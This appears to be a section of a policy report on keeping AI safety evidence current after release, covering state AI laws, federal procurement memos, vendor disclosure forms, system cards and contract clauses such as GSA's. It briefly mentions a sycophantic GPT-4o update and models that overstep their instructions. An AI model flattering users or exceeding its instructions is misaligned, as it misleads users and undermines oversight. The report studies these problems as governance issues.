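California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. They must review the framework at least once a year and publish any material change, with reasons, within 30 days. When they release a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one, they must also publish a report summarising their assessment of catastrophic risks and the extent to which outside evaluators took part.

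The law doesn't define "substantially modified". New weights with much greater capabilities would surely qualify. It is less clear whether a new system prompt or filter would, since either can change a product's behaviour without changing the model. The law also doesn't require an unchanged model to be tested again.

Developers have to report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, allows only 72 hours. Incident reports can reveal a failure that no test predicted, but only after it has happened and the developer has noticed it.

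Illinois's SB 315 goes further on outside checks by requiring annual audits from 2028, which would give outsiders a regular role that doesn't depend on a developer's invitation. But developers release models more often than once a year, so a buyer would probably learn more from an audit about the developer's habits than about the model currently on sale.

SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation of a developer's own framework, although Stelling and colleagues note that what counts as a violation is unclear. The rule makes published promises more credible, but it also gives developers a reason to promise less. For example, a company that commits to tests every three months risks a fine if it misses one, a risk it could largely avoid by committing instead to test "at appropriate trigger points".

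Both Anthropic and OpenAI now keep their legal commitments in separate documents from their voluntary ones. Anthropic says it handles laws such as SB 53 in separate compliance frameworks. OpenAI (2026) published its *Frontier Governance Framework* on May 28 for the same purpose, and says its *Preparedness Framework* includes practices that go beyond the law. This separation makes sense because the laws use their own definitions of catastrophic risk. But a buyer shouldn't assume that the state could fine OpenAI for breaking a promise that appears only in the *Preparedness Framework*.

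### What the rules would catch

The table lists the main requirements as of late 2026. Quotation marks show wording to which the rule attaches no measurable limit.

| Rule | What it requires after release | Force |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, version 3.4 | A Risk Report every 3 to 6 months, and an extra analysis for a "significantly more capable" model | Voluntary |
| OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, April 2025 | New evaluation if a "significant change" could bring a deployment to a capability threshold | Voluntary |
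| EU AI Act, large general-purpose models | Evaluation, risk reduction and incident reports | Binding |
| EU Code of Practice | An updated Model Report if its basis is "materially undermined", and a six-monthly check for the most capable models | Voluntary to sign; one way to comply with the Act |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Monitoring throughout use, and a new assessment after a substantial modification | Binding from December 2027 or August 2028 |
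| California's SB 53 | A new report for a "substantially modified" model, incident reports and a yearly review of the framework | Binding |
| New York's RAISE Act | Incident reports within 72 hours | Binding from January 1, 2027 |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Annual audits | Binding from 2028 |
| Commitments of September 2026 | Embedded evaluators and outside auditors | Voluntary |

Suppose an engineer's edit accidentally stops a filter from blocking questions about biological weapons. Once Anthropic noticed, its policy would require it to describe the change in its next Risk Report. OpenAI would have to review its safeguards once it had reasonable evidence that they were failing, and the EU's Code would probably require a new Model Report. These duties all depend on somebody finding the fault, and none of the rules clearly requires the developer to test the filter on the day of the edit.

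It is harder to say whether a much better scaffold requires a new assessment. Anthropic's old six-month trigger would have led to one for its most capable model, but the current policy leaves the decision to the company. Under OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, it depends on what "capabilities" means. If capabilities belong to the weights alone, a new scaffold doesn't change them, and OpenAI can skip the six-monthly update. An update may be due if they include what the model can do with the best available tools. OpenAI's practice of treating test results as a lower bound suggests this second reading.

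The sycophantic GPT-4o update would probably have triggered almost none of these rules. OpenAI began releasing it to users on April 24, 2025, nine days after issuing the current *Preparedness Framework*, which removed persuasion from the risks it tracks. The update had no obvious chance of reaching a threshold for biological weapons, hacking or AI research. The later *Frontier Governance Framework* covers harmful manipulation, such as election interference, but OpenAI calls its approach to that risk exploratory and expects to deal with it mostly through monitoring after release.

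## How do buyers use published safety documents?

Laws and company policies leave most decisions about retesting to developers, so buyers have to judge a product from documents and their own tests. The documents include system cards, questionnaires that sellers fill in, and reports or certificates from outside auditors. These cover different things, but a buyer in a hurry may treat any of them as proof that a product is safe.

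US federal purchasing is a useful example because agencies publish their instructions. Two 2025 memos from the White House Office of Management and Budget set the main rules. *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (M-25-22) covers AI purchases in general. *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (M-26-04) covers large language models and lists the documents that agencies must request.

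### One purchase, step by step

Suppose the US Department of Energy wants a chatbot to answer the public's questions about insulation rebates. The Department of Energy's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026), a letter to its contracting staff dated May 8, explains how to apply the memos. Together with M-25-22, it leads to roughly this sequence:

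| Stage | Main evidence | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Market research | Demonstrations, and any system cards already public | Which products might suit |
| Impact assessment | The department's own analysis of privacy, security, bias and human oversight | How risky the use is, and who has to approve it |
| Invitation to bid | The impact assessment | Which documents and test results bidders must send |
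| Choice of bidder | Cards, plans for bias testing, security certificates and trials of the product | Who gets the contract |
| Before launch | Tests of accuracy, bias, security and robustness | Whether to switch the chatbot on |
| During the contract | Notices of updates, and a yearly check by the contractor | Whether to keep it, fix it or stop using it |

A system card matters most when the department chooses a bidder. By then the department has normally finished the impact assessment, which for most purchases comes before the invitation to bid. But M-25-22 calls for vendors to supply information for that assessment if the use is high-impact, meaning that important decisions about people's rights, safety or access to services depend on the AI. The department can follow both instructions only if somebody updates the assessment after the bids arrive. The letter allows such updates but doesn't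 link them to the arrival of bids.

The rebate chatbot might not count as high-impact if it only explained the rules. It probably would count if it decided who got a rebate, and in that case the department's chief AI officer would have to agree in writing before the department awarded the contract. Lawyers and cybersecurity staff would also have to review the purchase. A good system card wouldn't remove any of these steps, because they depend on what the department does with the model.

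### The documents that agencies must request

M-26-04 carries out a July 2025 executive order called "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government". The order requires language models bought by agencies to follow two principles. "Truth-seeking" means giving accurate answers and admitting uncertainty, and "ideological neutrality" means not slanting answers towards a political position. To check this, an agency must ask every vendor for:

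- an acceptable use policy, which separates appropriate from inappropriate uses
- model, system or data cards, which often summarise the training, the risks, the measures against them and the model's benchmark scores
- guides or tutorials for users
- a way for users to report answers that break the two principles.

One kind of card can be enough, since the Office of Management and Budget notes that few vendors produce all three.

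An agency can ask for more if its planned use calls for it, such as when the public will use the chatbot. It can request the system prompt, a description of what the filters block, and details of any training done abroad. It can also request the methods and results of bias tests, such as tests that use pairs of prompts on political topics, and scores on both ambiguous and straightforward questions. Agencies are supposed to avoid demanding sensitive technical data such as the model's weights.

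Many agencies buy through a reseller or get a model as part of a larger product. They can ask what the seller has added, including filters, system prompts and fine-tuning. This is one of the most useful requests in the memo, because the developer's card can't describe changes that another company made later. But the request is optional, and a reseller can pass on information about the underlying model only if the developer cooperates.

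M-26-04 has a different purpose from most system cards. GPT-6 Astra's card is largely about misuse, hacking and models that overstep their instructions. An official checking for truth-seeking would need its results on factual errors and could skip the biology tests. The memo lets agencies use the documents more broadly when they compare bids, but only if the invitation to bid includes the relevant criteria. An agency that cares about resistance to jailbreaks therefore has to include that criterion in the invitation, before it sees any cards.

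In *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps*, Hickok (2026) objects that the memo sets no minimum level of detail, so vendors can send generic answers that agencies can't compare. She points out that xAI's card for Grok 4.1 doesn't contain the word "bias". An agency could accept that card as the second item on the list without learning anything about the memo's main concern. It would still have to get enough information from elsewhere to judge whether Grok complied, but the memo lets the agency decide how much is enough.

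Hickok's organisation, the Center for AI and Digital Policy, has lobbied for stricter purchasing rules, but the memo's text confirms her point about detail. The memo describes what cards "often" include without requiring any of it.

She also criticises the rule for existing contracts. Agencies need to change these only "to the extent practicable", but must do so before extending them. She says xAI signed an 18-month federal contract in September 2025. If the government found a change impracticable, that contract could run until about March 2027 without the new terms.

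### Is M-26-04 still in force?

M-26-04 was still in force in November 2026. It expires on December 11, 2027, two years after it was issued, unless the Office of Management and Budget decides otherwise. On October 20, 2026, the Pentagon's head of contracting policy told buyers that they had to comply with M-26-04, according to *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026). The Pentagon also gave them templates for choosing which documents to request, inviting bids and writing contracts.

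MeriTalk's *DOD Sets Contract Requirements for Procuring ‘Unbiased’ AI* reports that buyers can adjust the contract wording to the complexity and risk of each purchase. Two Pentagon offices could therefore ask the same vendor for different evidence. That makes sense if one office is buying a tool to summarise manuals and the other a tool to advise commanders, but it makes assessments harder to reuse.

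The midterm elections did not change the memo's status. Jones Walker's *AI After The Midterms, Or "What Divided Government Changes For Companies* (2026), a law firm's briefing from November 8, lists both purchasing memos among the policy tools the administration keeps. The firm expects the new Democratic majorities in Congress to hold hearings on how agencies vet AI vendors. Some agencies, however, are moving away from the memo's vocabulary. The General Services Administration, which arranges purchases for much of the government, has mostly dropped the phrase "unbiased AI principles" from its own contract clause, according to FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*.

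### Testing as well as reading

M-25-22 gives agencies a way to check the documents' claims. It tells them to seek demonstrations in conditions close to real use, and to test the products on offer "to the greatest extent practicable" before choosing one. It also tells them to consider building a test environment on their own networks.

The contract must let the agency evaluate the system regularly after the purchase, for example every three or six months. The Office of Management and Budget requires agencies to use their own test data, which should resemble the data the system handles in real use and be hidden from the vendor. Vendors must provide enough access and time for the evaluation. An agency may let the vendor run the tests instead, but it must watch closely and get results detailed enough to verify or, if possible, reproduce.

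A vendor that hosts the model still receives the test questions. M-25-22 offers some protection by requiring contracts to ban training commercial models on an agency's non-public data without the agency's consent.

Hickok objects that M-26-04 doesn't mention independent evaluation and leaves vendors to evaluate their own products. But M-26-04 is meant to complement M-25-22, so the duty to test still applies to language models. The stronger objection is that testing is required only where "practicable", so an agency without the staff or money can skip it. Hickok quotes a government statement that the models on USAI.gov, a federal site offering several companies' models, have no guardrails beyond those of their providers. An agency that neither tests the models nor adds protections depends entirely on its suppliers' documents.

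### What 39 vendors disclosed

The best evidence on how such documents work in practice comes from US cities, counties and states. In 2023 some of them founded the GovAI Coalition (unrelated to the research organisation GovAI), which now has more than 600 public-sector members. The coalition produced the AI FactSheet, a form with 23 open-ended questions about a product's purpose, training data, performance and oversight. Hundreds of vendors have used it, and the coalition keeps a searchable public registry of completed forms.

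*Disclosure or Marketing?* (Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) analyses 39 completed FactSheets and interviews with nine people from vendors and ten from public bodies. Two researchers with AI expertise scored the FactSheets separately, then settled disagreements by discussion. They used a transparency rubric from the Center for Democracy & Technology, a US advocacy group. The rubric gives 1 point for little or no relevant information, 2 for partial disclosure and 3 for substantial disclosure.

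Vendors did best on intended use, where 16 of the 39 got the top score. Many clearly described a job for the product, such as helping staff process building permits. Twenty-two got the lowest score on training data. One said it had trained its model on "tens of thousands of images" but didn't say what they showed. Ten others named the type of data, such as old permit files from municipalities, but rarely the places or people it came from.

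Most vendors also got their lowest scores on governance. Some left the question about responsible AI blank, gave a broken link or said their procedures were still in progress.

Twenty-one of the 39 reported no performance results. Eighteen of those mentioned a measure, such as accuracy or word error rate, but gave no number. Vendors that gave numbers often didn't explain how they got them. One claimed 90% accuracy "based on internal testing", without saying how large or difficult the test was. No vendor reported results on a public dataset, so a city could not compare two products or repeat a test.

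These scores measure what vendors wrote on the form, and a vendor that reported nothing may still have tested its product thoroughly. The rubric was not designed for this form, so the researchers had to decide which questions matched which criteria. The researchers also volunteered for the coalition and found their interviewees through it. Vendors that avoid such initiatives may disclose less.

The vendors were also much smaller than the companies usually discussed in this debate. Eight of the nine vendor interviewees worked at organisations with 50 people or fewer, and none worked at one with more than 200. Developers of frontier models publish far more test results. Most of the large providers in Abraham and Bucknall's study gave numerical safety results, although these are not the same as performance results.

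Many small vendors build their products on a large developer's model. A city that buys such a product may have a long system card for the model but a FactSheet with no results for the product residents will use.

### Why vendors treated the form as advertising

The coalition's registry is also a marketplace, so a completed FactSheet may be the first thing a potential customer reads about a product. Vendors told Kuehnert and colleagues that they wanted to stand out from competitors and reach as many customers as possible. In their answers, they promised to "revolutionize government operations" or offer "tireless, and patient support". When asked about performance, one vendor said its product cut report-writing time by 70 to 90 percent. That figure is useful to a buyer, but it doesn't show whether the reports are accurate.

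The same form had to serve buyers who wanted different information. A finance specialist at a city said they didn't care about the programming, only about how the product solved the problem. Other buyers wanted to know about the training data because they worried about harm to women and people of color.

Vendors also had reasons to leave out technical details. They assumed that anything they sent to a government might reach a competitor through freedom-of-information laws. One vendor saw its methods as its competitive edge and would not put them on the form. Small firms without a legal department may be especially cautious because they can't easily judge what is safe to reveal.

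In other cases, the vendor didn't know the answer. A firm that builds its product on GPT-4, for example, has no access to OpenAI's training data. Some vendors suggested adding standard answers for the most common underlying models. This would save work and reduce vague statements, but it would not show a city how the finished product performs.

A stricter form might help with some of these problems. If it asked for the number of test cases, where they came from and how many the system got wrong, "high accuracy" would not be an acceptable answer. It would help less with trade secrets or missing information from the developer. The EU's AI Act will require providers of high-risk systems to write technical documentation, but Kuehnert and colleagues say it is an open question whether compulsory disclosure produces better answers.

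### What a security certificate covers

Agencies often relied on SOC 2 reports or certificates for ISO standards when a FactSheet had too little information to judge a product's quality. This is understandable, since an independent auditor has checked the company against known criteria and a purchasing officer can ask for the result without understanding machine learning. Kuehnert and colleagues note that no comparable certificates exist for a model's behaviour, its bias or its suitability for a particular job.

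SOC 2 is an accountant's report on a service company's controls over its systems and its customers' data. It always covers security, and the company can add other subjects, such as privacy or availability. A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on one date, while a Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period of months. An auditor might check, for example, that the company promptly removes former employees' access to customer records.

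ISO/IEC 42001 is more relevant because it is a standard for managing AI. To be certified, an organisation must show that it has assigned responsibility for its AI systems, assesses their risks and effects, and reviews and improves its procedures. The certificate covers the organisation's management system, not the answers a particular model gives.

A company could therefore hold both and still sell a chatbot that tells residents they don't qualify for a benefit when they do. A vendor's SOC 2 report may also cover the vendor's own servers but not those of the developer whose model it uses. Similarly, Hickok says that FedRAMP, the federal security approval for cloud services, would catch security weaknesses but wouldn't help detect bias.

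Buyers can reasonably require bidders to have a security certificate. A city shouldn't send residents' records to a company that can't protect them, however accurate its chatbot is. But it is a mistake to give a product extra credit for accuracy or resistance to jailbreaks because its maker has a certificate.

### What a system card leaves out for a buyer

A system card from a large developer has many more results than a typical FactSheet, but the developer wrote it for everyone who might use the model. It can't cover the documents, filters and tools that a particular vendor adds, or show whether the model answers questions about Ohio's insulation rebates correctly. To check that, the buyer needs its own test questions, as M-25-22 recommends.

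Cards are also hard to compare. If one developer reports that its model refused 95% of harmful requests and another reports 90%, the second may have used harder requests. Each developer chooses its own prompts, graders and settings, and M-26-04 doesn't standardise them. A card is usually better for comparing a model with its predecessor, because the developer can run the same test on both. A buyer who wants to compare two companies' products would do better to run the same questions on both.

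A buyer also has to match the card to the version it will actually receive, which providers' naming often makes difficult.

### Results with and without safeguards

Many of a card's results come from the model alone, with its filters switched off, while others come from the protected product, and a buyer needs both kinds of result. The table shows two imaginary products that each receive 10,000 harmful requests.

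| | Product A | Product B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers without the filter | 800 (8%) | 100 (1%) |
| Harmful answers with the filter | 40 (0.4%) | 40 (0.4%) |
| Share of harmful answers that the filter stops | 95% | 60% |

A card that gave only the protected results would make A and B look equally safe, even though A depends much more on its filter. If the filter fails or a reseller leaves it out, A gives 20 times as many harmful answers as it does with the filter, while B gives two and a half times as many. A card with only the unprotected results would mislead customers who always use the filter, because A would look eight times as dangerous as B.

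The right figure depends on how the buyer gets the model. A company that uses the developer's own chatbot needs the result measured with that chatbot's safeguards. A customer of Microsoft's Azure service gets OpenAI's models with Microsoft's default filters, which may not stop the same share of harmful answers as OpenAI's. That customer needs the result measured without safeguards, plus separate evidence about Microsoft's filters. A security team with fewer restrictions on its access needs results for that access level, since GPT-6 Astra wrote far more working exploits under the Daybreak Blue setting than under standard access.

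That comparison is useful because the task stayed the same and only the access changed. Astra's refusal results for biology and hacking don't show how much the filters contribute, because each comes from only one configuration. To show that, a developer has to run the same requests through both configurations and report how many harmless requests each one blocks.

### How private companies buy

There is little independent evidence on how private companies use system cards. Much of the available advice comes from vendors and law firms, which often sell help with following it. The advice covers what buyers should ask for, but not what they read or whether it changes their choice. A company may demand better evidence than a city because it has more money and technical staff, or it may trust a well-known brand and skip the system card.

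Banks are a partial exception, because regulators examine how they manage their suppliers. On November 4, 2026, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises US national banks, issued a framework for examining banks' use of generative AI and agents. *OCC's New AI Supervisory Framework*, in the National Law Review, says examiners may look at supplier risk, limits on what a system can do, tests of its controls, and the bank's ability to suspend it.

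These questions concern the system in the bank's own setting, so a developer's card could answer only some of them. The framework creates no new requirements, and it describes what examiners may consider, not how banks buy. It may still lead banks to ask their suppliers for more evidence.

### A start to a conversation, or false assurance?

Kuehnert and colleagues argue that a FactSheet works best as the start of a conversation. One vendor, asked when its product performs badly, replied that this depended entirely on the use case. That answer is worthless as evidence, but a city can describe its own use and ask again. Another vendor said it controls bias through mandatory human review. The city could ask who the reviewers are, how many answers they read and how often they overrule the system.

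Vendors may also be more open in such a conversation than on a public form. A privacy specialist at one city said a vendor had answered as well as it could because it knew the questions weren't a "gotcha". The answers were imperfect, but the two sides could work on them together. If the agency treated each incomplete answer as a failure, vendors would learn to write less.

The opposing worry is that officials will take a completed document as proof that someone checked the product. The coalition mainly reviews whether a FactSheet is complete, not whether its claims are accurate, and many agencies lack the expertise to judge them. An official can put a card, a FactSheet and a SOC 2 report in the file and approve the purchase without anyone having tried the product. If something goes wrong, the file will still show that the official followed the procedure. The researchers therefore advise the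 coalition not to base a quality certification on FactSheets alone, but to combine them with pilots, audits and tests.

Both arguments are sound, and which one applies depends largely on whether the buyer asks follow-up questions. Getting answers is easier from a small vendor, whose chief executive may reply to a city's email, than from a frontier developer that publishes one system card for millions of customers. A large federal agency may have enough bargaining power to get answers from OpenAI or Anthropic, but a town that buys through a reseller probably doesn't, so it has to rely mostly on what the card already says.

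A buyer in that position can still use the card to rule products out. If the developer admits that a model often invents facts, the town has good reason not to let it advise residents unsupervised. A favourable card is weaker evidence, because the town's product, residents and questions may all differ from those in the tests. The town could run a small test of its own by giving the chatbot fifty real questions from residents and having the staff who normally deal with them check the answers. If the chatbot got ten wrong, the town would know enough to stop, even if the card was favourable.

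## What can a contract do to keep safety evidence current?

A buyer can test a chatbot before signing a contract, but the seller can change the chatbot a week later. The contract can restrict such changes, or require the seller to announce them and give the buyer time to test the new version. Each of these terms has a drawback for the buyer or the seller.

### Terms a buyer can ask for

| Term | What the buyer gains | Cost to the buyer | Cost to the seller |
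|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed version | Old results still describe the model | Missed fixes and improvements | Keeping old models running |
| Notice of changes | Time to decide what to re-test | Staff to read the notices and act on them | Paperwork, and perhaps slower releases |
| Old and new versions side by side | A direct comparison on the same questions | Running every test twice | Computers for both versions |
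| Acceptance test | The right to refuse a version that fails | Writing questions and checking answers | Late or lost payment |
| Right to re-test | Checks on the live product | Repeated testing | Extra traffic, and possibly bad publicity |
| Suspension and exit | A way to stop using an unsafe product | A replacement, or staff to do the work | Lost income |

Fixing the version in a contract keeps old test results valid only if the contract covers the whole product. If it names only the model snapshot, the seller can still replace the filter or rewrite the system prompt. The buyer should list every component that must stay the same, with an exception for urgent security repairs.

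Notice is more useful if the buyer can try the new version before the switch. The buyer can then ask both versions the same questions and repeat the ones on which the new version did worse, to see whether the difference was due to chance.

An acceptance test is one that a product has to pass before the buyer pays for it or moves to a new version. The contract should state where the questions come from, who marks the answers and how many errors are too many. If the product's true error rate is p, its chance of passing a test of n questions with at most c errors is

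P(pass) = Σ C(n, k) pᵏ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed over k = 0, 1, …, c,

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose which k answers are wrong. The table applies this to a city that tests a chatbot on 200 independent questions from residents.

| True error rate | Chance of passing if the city allows 4 errors | Chance of passing if it allows 1 error |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95% | 40% |
| 2% | 63% | 9% |
| 5% | 3% | 0.04% |

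With four errors allowed, the city will almost always reject a product that is wrong 5% of the time, but will often accept one that is wrong 2% of the time. The stricter limit prevents that, but it also rejects most products that are wrong 1% of the time. A seller will therefore want a lenient limit, and the fairest compromise is usually a longer test.

### What the GSA clause requires

The General Services Administration (GSA) issued contract clause GSAR 552.239-7001 on September 28, 2026. Its title mentions only safeguarding data, but it also covers model changes, testing, suspension and exit. It took effect on October 19 as a class deviation, which lets GSA use it before formal rulemaking.

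MeriTalk's *GSA’s New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect* reports that the clause applies to new GSA solicitations from that date. Contracting officers can also add it to existing contracts. *GSA Acquisition Regulation (GSAR) Class Deviations in Response to Executive Order 14275* (Koses, 2026) requires "appropriate consideration" for this, which in contract law means something of value in return.

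The clause applies only if a language model is a material feature of what the government is buying, and government data goes directly into the model or comes out of it. A chatbot that answers the public's questions would normally qualify. A contractor's own chatbot for drafting internal emails would not, nor would a product in which the model plays an incidental part. In those two cases, the clause is automatically removed from the contract unless the contracting officer specifies otherwise.

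The table combines the deadlines listed in Legal 500's *GSA’s New AI Contracting Clause* (2026) with a seven-day rule that FedScoop quotes.

| Event | When the contractor must tell the government |
|---|---|
| Material change, such as adding or replacing a model | 30 calendar days before the change |
| Material change that materially weakens safeguards, performance or truthfulness, or increases bias | Within 7 calendar days |
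| A provider's decision to retire a model | Within 5 business days of the provider's own notice |
| Material violation of the clause | Within 72 hours of actually knowing about it |
| Security incident that may affect government data | Within 72 hours of discovery, then daily updates |

A replacement model with weaker safeguards could require both the 30-day and the seven-day notice. Emergency changes have separate rules. If a third-party provider retires a model, the contractor must use its best efforts to give the government access to the successor, but Legal 500 lists no period when both models must be available.

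The seven-day rule applies only if both the change and its effect are material. The wording FedScoop quotes sets no numerical threshold for either. A contractor could conclude that a rise in harmful answers from 1% to 1.5% is too small to report, and an agency could reasonably disagree.

The government also reserves the right to run automated assessments for bias, truthfulness, safety, "unsolicited ideological content" and any other factors it chooses. It can suspend use of the model at any time. This puts an agency in a strong position because it doesn't have to prove a fault before switching the product off. But a seller can't know in advance every assessment its product will have to pass.

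*‘Hallelujah’* (Will, 2026) reports that some civil-society groups share this concern. Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, supports tests for bias but worries that officials could label content ideological to justify not working with a company. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology thinks the final version still leaves officials some room for political pressure, but less than the drafts did.

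Other parts of the clause help an agency investigate a problem or leave the contractor. If a system works through intermediate steps, such as searching documents, the contractor must provide a summary of the recorded steps and an audit trail that the agency's software can read. These records could show which document an answer came from, but they don't have to explain the model's internal reasoning. The contractor must also let the agency export its data in open or standard formats.

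If the government terminates an order because of the contractor's failure, the contractor is liable for decommissioning costs only up to 25% of the order's value. On a $400,000 order, the contractor would pay at most $100,000. If removing the product and moving its data cost $250,000, the agency would have to pay the other $150,000. An agency that expects removal to be difficult should budget for its share before it buys.

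### From March to September

GSA circulated one draft in March 2026 and another in June, and industry objected to both.

| | March draft | June draft | Final clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | AI that the government buys, and many tools that contractors use in their work | Any contract in which a language model processes government data | Purchases in which the model is a material feature and handles government data directly |
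| Foreign AI | Banned | Ban removed | Preference for US systems, and disclosure of changes made for foreign governments |
| Duties for suppliers | Notice before the contractor adds or materially changes a service provider | Separate duties for four kinds of supplier | Duties for subcontractors that handle government data in AI work |
| Suspension | For non-compliance | Until the contractor has dealt with performance problems | At any time |
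| Decommissioning costs | "Reasonable" costs | Capped | Capped at 25% of the order |

The March draft drew objections partly because of its reach. The law firm Baker Botts warned that the draft could affect a contractor that merely used a coding assistant while performing a contract. Companies on GSA's Multiple Award Schedule, a large set of standing federal contracts, would have had 60 days to accept the terms or lose their place.

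According to Crowell & Moring's *AI for Government*, the March draft would also have stopped contractors from using their own discretionary policies as grounds for refusing to produce some outputs. If a provider had complied by switching off some refusals, the refusal rates in its system card would no longer have described the government's version of the model.

By June, much of the argument concerned flow-down, the practice of passing a contract's duties on to subcontractors. PSC (2026), an association of federal contractors, called the flow-down duties unworkable for developers of open-weight models, who may not know that a contractor is using their weights. BSA, a software industry group, argued that companies providing services based on language models probably could not comply without building and running custom systems for the government.

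GSA met part of this objection by tying flow-down to the handling of government data. Nvidia had asked for this over the summer, arguing that obligations should depend on who handles the data, not who developed the model. The change spares developers who have no contact with the government's work. But if one company develops a model and another hosts it, the developer may never handle government data, so the obligations may not cover the company most likely to learn of a new weakness in the model.

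Sellers also objected that the clause overrides their commercial terms. Mondaq (2026) reports that many had expected to rely on those terms, and that the final version keeps the override. The objection has some merit where a provider serves every customer from one system, because the provider can't easily delay an update for a single agency. The revisions didn't all favour industry, since the suspension right is broader in the final clause than in the June draft.

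### A replaced filter and a late reseller

Suppose an agency buys a chatbot from a reseller to answer questions about insulation rebates, under a contract that includes the clause. The reseller gets the model and its safety filter from a large provider. On December 1 the provider replaces the filter without changing the model and tells nobody. The reseller finds out on December 21.

The reseller owed the agency 30 days' notice only if the new filter was a material change under the contract. Replacing the model is a material change, according to Legal 500, but adding a filter is a less obvious case. If the filter counts, notice was due on November 1, seven weeks before the reseller knew there was anything to report.

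The seven-day notice fits the case better if the new filter is materially weaker. FedScoop's account doesn't specify when the seven days begin. The deadline passed on December 8 if they run from the change, but it is December 28 if they run from the reseller's discovery. It would be sensible for the reseller to tell the agency immediately rather than rely on the later date, and for future contracts to state when the period starts.

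A stricter filter could require the same notice. If it blocked ordinary questions about flammable insulation, for instance, the chatbot would perform worse even though it gave fewer dangerous answers.

The retirement notice doesn't apply, because the model is still in service. The security-incident notice applies only if the new filter may have affected government data, for example by letting the chatbot reveal applicants' addresses. If missing an earlier deadline counts as a material violation, the reseller also has to report that violation within 72 hours of knowing about it, in this case by December 24.

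The provider knew about the new filter from the start, but the reseller has to rely on the provider's announcements or run its own tests. The announcements may not help much. Abraham and Bucknall found that eight of nine providers publish release notes, but only two explicitly flag changes that affect safety.

If the agency's questions pass through the provider's servers, the provider handles government data, so the reseller should have passed the relevant duties on to it. But a provider that sold access under its standard terms may not have agreed to those duties, and the reseller is still responsible to the agency. Legal 500 advises contractors to update their supplier agreements. If the provider had to report every filter change within two days, the reseller would have five days left to check the effect and notify the agency, even if the seven-day notice period started with the change.

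The agency can test the complete chatbot without waiting for anyone to notify it. Suppose it sent 400 harmful requests before launch and got four harmful answers, or 1%. It repeats the test on December 22 and gets 16, or 4%. If nothing had changed, a gap this large would occur only about 1% of the time. This is good evidence that the product has become less safe, though not that the filter is the cause.

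Without the earlier results, the agency would know only that 4% of the requests produce harmful answers. That might still justify a suspension, but it wouldn't show whether the product had got worse. The agency also can't test the filter in isolation unless the provider gives it separate access.

The account the agency uses for its test can affect the result. For example, an account that sends hundreds of harmful requests might get the stricter refusals that OpenAI applies to higher-risk accounts. The chatbot would then look safer in the test than it is for the public. The contract should therefore require a test account with the same safeguards as the live service, and ensure that testing doesn't change those safeguards.

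### Terms of service that restrict testing

A right to re-test can conflict with the provider's standard terms. According to Abraham and Bucknall, six of nine providers have terms that could restrict benchmarking. Only Cohere mentions benchmarking explicitly, prohibiting use of its service "for any other benchmarking or competitive purposes". The other five, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and xAI, have broader rules against using their services to compete with them.

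The five broader rules probably don't prevent a city from comparing two chatbots before buying one, because the city isn't building a rival product. They are more likely to restrict a consultancy that tests models for clients and also sells its own AI tools. Cohere's wording could cause problems for either.

Providers have enforced such rules at least once. In July 2025, Anthropic withdrew OpenAI's access to Claude under a clause on competing products, and according to press reports at the time, benchmarking was among its concerns. OpenAI is one of Anthropic's main competitors, so the case is weak evidence of how Anthropic would treat a city. A small customer may still avoid testing if it fears losing a service it depends on.

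Hosts can add their own restrictions. Together AI, for example, bans "competitive analysis or benchmarking". So a buyer who uses a model through a host needs to check the host's terms as well as the developer's.

The GSA clause gives federal agencies a way around this. *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, an alert from the law firm Wiley, explains that the clause takes precedence over conflicting terms of service, including those a user accepts with a click. A reseller can't use its own standard terms to stop the agency's assessment. But the reseller may have promised the provider not to benchmark the model, so it should get the provider's permission before signing the government contract.

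Other buyers need to negotiate a similar permission. It should let the buyer and its chosen testers evaluate the service, keep the results, and show them to auditors and regulators, even if the standard terms prohibit this. The seller can fairly ask for limits on traffic, private notice of any new jailbreak, and a promise not to train a competing model on the answers.

Abraham and Bucknall propose legal protection for public-interest benchmarking, which might require testers to publish their methods, have no commercial purpose and notify the provider within a set period. This would help outside researchers, but it might not cover a company testing a product it wants to buy, because the company has a commercial purpose and may want to keep its questions secret to reuse them. Buyers would still need a contract that permits them to test.

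### If the test turns out to be faulty

Evidence can also lose value when someone finds a mistake in the test. After the security company Irregular traced several of the 2026 evaluation incidents to a problem in one scenario, the trade publication SC Media recommended that customers have a contractual right to hear about such mistakes from their evaluator. The evaluator would have to tell them even if it had finished the work and been paid months earlier.

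The evaluator's customer is usually the developer, not the company or agency that later buys the model. Every contract therefore has to include the duty to report a fault, so that the evaluator tells the developer, the developer tells the reseller, and the reseller tells the buyer. If one contract lacks it, the buyer may learn of the fault only by rereading the system card. For example, a hospital that had saved the first edition of GPT-6 Astra's card would still have had the wrong scores on a health benchmark after OpenAI corrected them in September.

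A useful notice would identify the affected results, explain how the fault could have changed them, and state whether the evaluator will repeat the test. To write one, the evaluator needs records of:

- the snapshot, safeguards and settings in each run
- the version of the test environment, including its internet access
- the date, the scoring method and the full transcripts
- everyone who received the results.

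Suppose an evaluator discovers that version 12 of its test environment sometimes gave models the answers. If it recorded the version used for each run, it can find the affected runs, say 40 runs on three models. Without those records, it would have to warn every customer or hope that the fault didn't matter. The buyer also needs to record which results each of its decisions relied on.

These records have to last for as long as anyone relies on the test. Under the GSA clause, contractors must delete government data, including backups, when a contract ends, unless the contracting officer directs otherwise. An agency's test questions and the chatbot's answers probably count as government data, so the agency should export them before the contractor deletes them, or arrange for the contractor to keep them.

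Evaluators may resist the duty, since each notice could damage their reputation or lead to a claim for compensation. Buyers would also gain little from a notice about every small bug. A reasonable compromise would require notice only if a fault might change a published conclusion or could have affected a real system outside the test.

### Retired versions, small buyers and unread notices

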